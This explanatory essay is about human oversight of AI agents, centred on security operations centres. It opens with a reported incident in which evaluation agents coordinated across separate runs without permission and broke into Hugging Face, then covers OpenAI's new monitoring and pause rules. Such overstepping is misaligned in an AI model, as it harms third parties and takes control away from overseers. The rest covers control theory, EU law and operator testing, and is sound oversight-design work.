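OpenAI now uses software to monitor AI agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Under new rules, the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

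In June, the evaluation continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. Under the pause rule, it should now stop unless someone shows that the alert is false. That seems right for evaluations, where a needless pause wastes some computing time and causes delay, but the same rule could cause a serious outage if applied to the payments server on the night shift.

Even so, the rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff had traced the alert to a known evaluation within the research environment, so they could have dismissed it. Much therefore depends on another planned change, a list of behaviours that require escalation whatever their apparent cause. OpenAI says the list will include agents coordinating across separate runs without permission, which is what the responders saw in June. It will also specify which teams must join a response and who may pause work, isolate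 systems or approve a restart. According to Lee, the Cloud Security Alliance's paper similarly recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone have authority in advance to shut it down.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff had already studied that attack, so the claim provides little evidence of how well the monitoring will detect an unfamiliar one. The claim also doesn't cover how the person paged would have responded, particularly if earlier pages had been false alarms.

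## How to tell whether the human is in control

OpenAI's on-call staff had the power to stop the evaluation on 27 June, but they let it continue because they did not understand the agents' messages. Formal authority is therefore not enough to show that people are in control. To check whether they are, a team needs a definition of control that excludes uninformed or powerless operators, and a way to test its own operators against it.

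### Conditions for the whole system

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand that people remain in charge of the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that designers could use. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

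**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and would have acted differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. For example, software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent on the night shift could make the same kind of mistake. If every intruder in the past year logged in after midnight, an agent that isolates any laptop in use after midnight will have an excellent record until it isolates the laptop of an employee working late on the payroll.

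**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person may have acted much earlier, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they decided to drink. The condition fails if one person has the understanding and another has the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. A security team has the same gap if the engineer who wrote a containment rule knows when it fails but the operator who answers for it does not.

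Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the system acts. Pilots normally defer to collision-avoidance equipment in a split-second emergency, but they have a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must make this check possible. This suggests giving the night-shift operator a short, readable list of what the agents may do alone.

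### Conditions for the person on duty

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who oversees an AI system actually reduces its risks. They give four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does, or change its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only the appearance of power.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available actions. They don't need perfect knowledge.
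- **Self-control.** The person can make a decision and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. An operator whose bonus depends on uninterrupted payments may not want to cut off the payments server.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A manager therefore can't make an operator morally responsible just by writing that responsibility into the job description.

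Under time pressure, people can lose the ability to judge a decision before they lose the ability to stop it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that Patriot operators had about 15 seconds to reject a decision in automatic mode. That was enough time to press a button, but not to rule out a false target and confirm by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

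### A containment action that takes two seconds

Suppose an agent isolates the second laptop two seconds after the stolen finance account logs in to it. It acts under a pre-authorised rule that the finance and security teams agreed a month ago. The operator is reading the chat and finds out afterwards.

This action can meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. The agent checked both logs, as the rule required, and would not have isolated the laptop if either had shown nothing. The people who agreed on the rule understood what isolation would do and accepted responsibility for it.

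By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the operator was not an effective overseer of the isolation, because they didn't know about it and couldn't have prevented it. But causal power includes power over an action's effects, and the operator can reconnect the laptop, so they can be an effective overseer of how long the isolation lasts. The teams may have met all four conditions when they wrote the rule, and Sterz and colleagues say their definition can apply to people in other roles.

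Small changes to the example make the answers differ in other ways:

| What happens | Is the system under meaningful human control? | Is the operator an effective overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule still fits, and the laptop can be reconnected | Yes | Only of how long the isolation lasts |
| The rule lets the agent erase the laptop, which the teams chose knowingly | Yes | No, because the operator can't undo it |
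| The laptop took over the warehouse's label printing last week, and nobody changed the rule | No, because the agent ignores a reason that now matters | Yes, if the operator knows about the printing and reconnects the laptop in time |
| The operator sees a mistake but leaves a disliked colleague's laptop isolated | Probably, because a controlled system can serve a bad purpose | No, because the operator's intentions don't fit the role |

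The answers differ because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge the whole arrangement, while Sterz and colleagues judge one person in it. A team needs to judge both, because even the best operator can't restore an erased disk in time, and even a carefully written rule can become wrong within a month as the organisation changes. Every rule should therefore have a review date and a named owner.

### What Article 14 requires

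The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues quote it, the people assigned to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
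- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organisations using such systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these requirements, but almost nothing about intentions. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. This omission is serious for an incident-response agent, because an intruder can write to the logs it reads.

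Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision. Technical standards may eventually clarify whether a 30-second veto counts as effective oversight, but Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide such cases.

Most incident response tools fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity. But components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify as safety components, according to a passage of the Act reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of software that looks for intruders on an electricity grid's networks and alerts security staff. This software is out of scope, partly because it runs independently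 of the systems that control the grid.

An agent that could disconnect those control systems is harder to classify, and the Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. They treat software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but exclude it if it detects them for a human operator to check. The eight agents on the night shift protect an ordinary company's network, so Article 14 probably does not cover them.

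As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The requirements for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether the requirements cover an AI agent already on the market may depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

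### Does required oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people can't do this reliably. Requiring oversight then leaves the risk in place and makes a faulty system easier to justify, because somebody is officially checking it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it as proposed, and then to submit the plan to democratic review.

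Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people did catch automated errors in some studies, and that it would be wrong to dismiss oversight before defining what makes it effective. This answers a blanket rejection of oversight, but not Green's demand for evidence before deployment. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

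Holding back an agent until the evidence is complete may leave an intruder free to act. This risk is a good reason to deploy the agent with small, reversible powers, but it does not justify telling customers or regulators that an operator is overseeing the agent if nobody has tested whether the operator can do so.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

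A fatal crash involving Uber's self-driving test car shows why this is hard to judge. The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled its factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This fits Elish's description even though investigators also found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, because an operator who is at fault can still carry blame that belongs to others.

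One reply to Elish is that people pay more attention if they expect to answer for the result. Sterz and colleagues accept that this may happen, but warn that accountability can also discourage operators from intervening. If every override requires a written report and approvals require none, an unsure operator will tend to approve. A better reply is to divide responsibility by who had power and knowledge, as both sets of conditions allow. The engineer who set a 15-second veto window and the manager who approved it would then answer for that choice.

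Operators seem to notice when they lack real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those who had one. These self-reports don't show whom other people would have blamed, but an operator who feels unconnected to a crash may make less effort to prevent the next one.

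### What a team can measure

A team can test each condition for effective oversight. Most of the tests need cases where the team already knows the right answer, so it has to create some. One such case is a planted fault, a deliberately wrong finding or proposal that the team inserts among the agents' real ones.

| Measure | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults caught | Epistemic access and self-control | The planted faults may be easier than real ones |
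| Time to a correct intervention | Causal power | An average leaves out faults that nobody corrected |
| Accuracy of overrides | Epistemic access and judgement | Operators may override only the obvious cases |
| Answers when a simulation freezes | Situation awareness | Expecting questions may change what people look at |
| Workload ratings | Strain that could undermine self-control | People can feel comfortable while missing a lot |

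A team can learn little about intentions from these measures. It has to look for them in the design of the job, for example by checking whether the person expected to shut down a service is also rewarded for keeping it running.

Approval counts mainly show how many requests the agents made. Agreement rates, like Claude Code's 93% approval rate, are little better because they can't be used to tell a careful operator from a careless one. A better agent will raise them even if the operator has stopped reading the requests.

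Measuring **override accuracy** requires two figures. Suppose the agents make 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and an operator overrides 30, including 12 of the wrong ones. The operator has caught 60% of the wrong proposals, but only 40% of the overrides were justified.

The time to a correct intervention should run from when the fault appears to when the correction takes effect. If an operator corrects six of ten faults in an average of 40 seconds and never notices the other four, reporting only the 40-second average is misleading. A better measure is the share of faults the operator corrected before the harm became hard to undo.

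Researchers can measure **situation awareness** by freezing a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanking the displays and asking questions. On the night shift, they might ask which machines the finance account has reached, which sessions belong to the intruder, and where the intruder will probably go next. These questions cover Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and the researchers can check the answers because they control the simulation.

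Cummings and colleagues object that the freeze may disrupt the task and that people who expect questions may behave differently. They also note that researchers disagree about how closely situation awareness is related to performance. One precaution is to freeze only some of the drills and check whether operators perform differently in the rest. Asking operators to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption, but Cummings and colleagues say it reveals more about how people judge themselves than about what they know.

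The usual workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A high score after a drill is a useful warning, but a low score is little reassurance, because the students who supervised four drones for two hours rated their workload as fairly low even while they left more requests unanswered.

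### No misses in 60 planted faults

Suppose an operator catches all 60 faults that the team has planted. It would be wrong to conclude that the operator never misses any. By the formula used earlier for AI triage, the highest miss rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

A single miss would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

At one planted fault per shift and four shifts a week, testing one operator on 60 faults takes 15 weeks. The 300 or so faults needed for a limit of 1% would take nearly a year and a half. A team of ten could collect 60 results in under two weeks by pooling them, but the pooled figure could hide one operator who misses far more than the others.

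The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If half of the 60 faults came on quiet nights and half during drills with eight busy agents, each condition has only 30 results, which support a limit of about 9.5%. The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and resemble real ones. Sixty copies of the same wrong finding would mainly test whether the operator remembers it.

The team should also plant correct proposals that look suspicious, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Matched pairs of proposals would test whether the operator responds to the right facts. For example, one proposal might concern an intruder on the payments server and the other a real late payment run, with the finance team's note as the only difference between them.

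### What airport screening shows

Airports have used planted items for more than two decades. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to report it. The screener then gets a message that the item was a test, or that they missed one.

In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether airports could use these results to judge individual screeners. They recommended collecting results for long enough to get a large sample, and using a large, representative library of threat images. An image's difficulty also depends on the object's angle and how cluttered the bag is, so two screeners' scores may not be comparable. Faults in an agent's findings will likewise vary in how hard they are to spot.

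Planted items may also improve performance by making targets less rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated luggage for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more when targets were rare. In another experiment, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards.

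For a security team, this is a reason both to plant faults and to distrust the resulting score. If planted faults are much more common than real ones, operators will be more alert during the test than they would be without it, so the score may no longer apply if the team stops planting faults. Conklin and colleagues hope to use this effect deliberately. They suggest that the forced reviews in their untested proposal would make the automation's reliability appear to vary, as it did for the people who caught more failures in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment.

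A planted image tests whether the screener can read an X-ray, but not whether the checkpoint stops weapons. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Some tests involved items hidden on the body, so the result is weak evidence of how well screeners read X-rays. A SOC similarly needs occasional tests of the whole response, in which a hired attacker enters the network and the team has to detect, escalate and contain the intrusion.

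Planting faults in a live queue requires precautions. The software must intercept the operator's command so that a test never isolates a real server. It should reveal the test as soon as the operator answers, because operators left guessing may dismiss a real intrusion as an exercise. The team should also stop planting faults once it declares an incident. This leaves the busiest conditions untested, so the team has to cover them in drills.

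### Drills that people can't predict

In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well airline pilots' emergency training carries over to surprises. Eighteen pilots faced three emergencies in a simulator, first as they usually appeared in training and then in less predictable circumstances. When the emergencies appeared as they did in training, nearly all the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way. When they came unexpectedly, the responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. Training had taught the pilots how to respond to each emergency but had given them little practice in recognising it.

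Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in 2018 with 20 pilots. One group practised a set of problems in a predictable order, and the other practised with more variety and less warning. In a later surprise test, the second group applied what they had learned more successfully. The study was small, and controlling an aircraft is very different from judging a login.

Both studies suggest that a SOC should vary its drills. If every exercise begins with an announcement and ends with the team isolating a server, operators will practice isolating servers but not deciding whether to. Some drills should have an agent give a convincing but false account, and in others the right response should be to leave the server connected. The team should also use the stop control in a drill, to find out whether it works and whether operators feel free to use it.

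### Practice without automation

Drills are too infrequent to keep every skill fresh. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

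An operator's work is almost entirely made up of such mental tasks, so it may suffer more from lack of practice than hand flying does. The pilots' results also suggested that people who actively follow what the automation is doing retain their mental skills better. That would help explain why time at the controls is a poor measure of readiness.

A short return to manual work can also make people better monitors, at least for a while. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do an automated monitoring task manually for ten minutes, then switched the automation back on. These people then caught more automation failures than those who had used the automation throughout. Because the improvement appeared within a single session, it is better evidence that manual work relieves the out-of-the-loop problem than that it preserves skills over several years. Cummings and colleagues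 mention switching automation off for a period every hour to keep operators alert, but only as an illustration.

No comparable experiment appears to have tested SOC analysts who work with AI agents. A team could run a small version by having each operator investigate one closed case per shift from the raw logs before reading the agent's finding. The exercise would keep the operator in practice, and comparing the two conclusions would reveal some of the agent's mistakes. If each case takes 30 minutes, this would take up about 6% of an eight-hour shift. Over several months, the team could compare these operators with colleagues who don't do the exercise, using the same planted faults for both groups.
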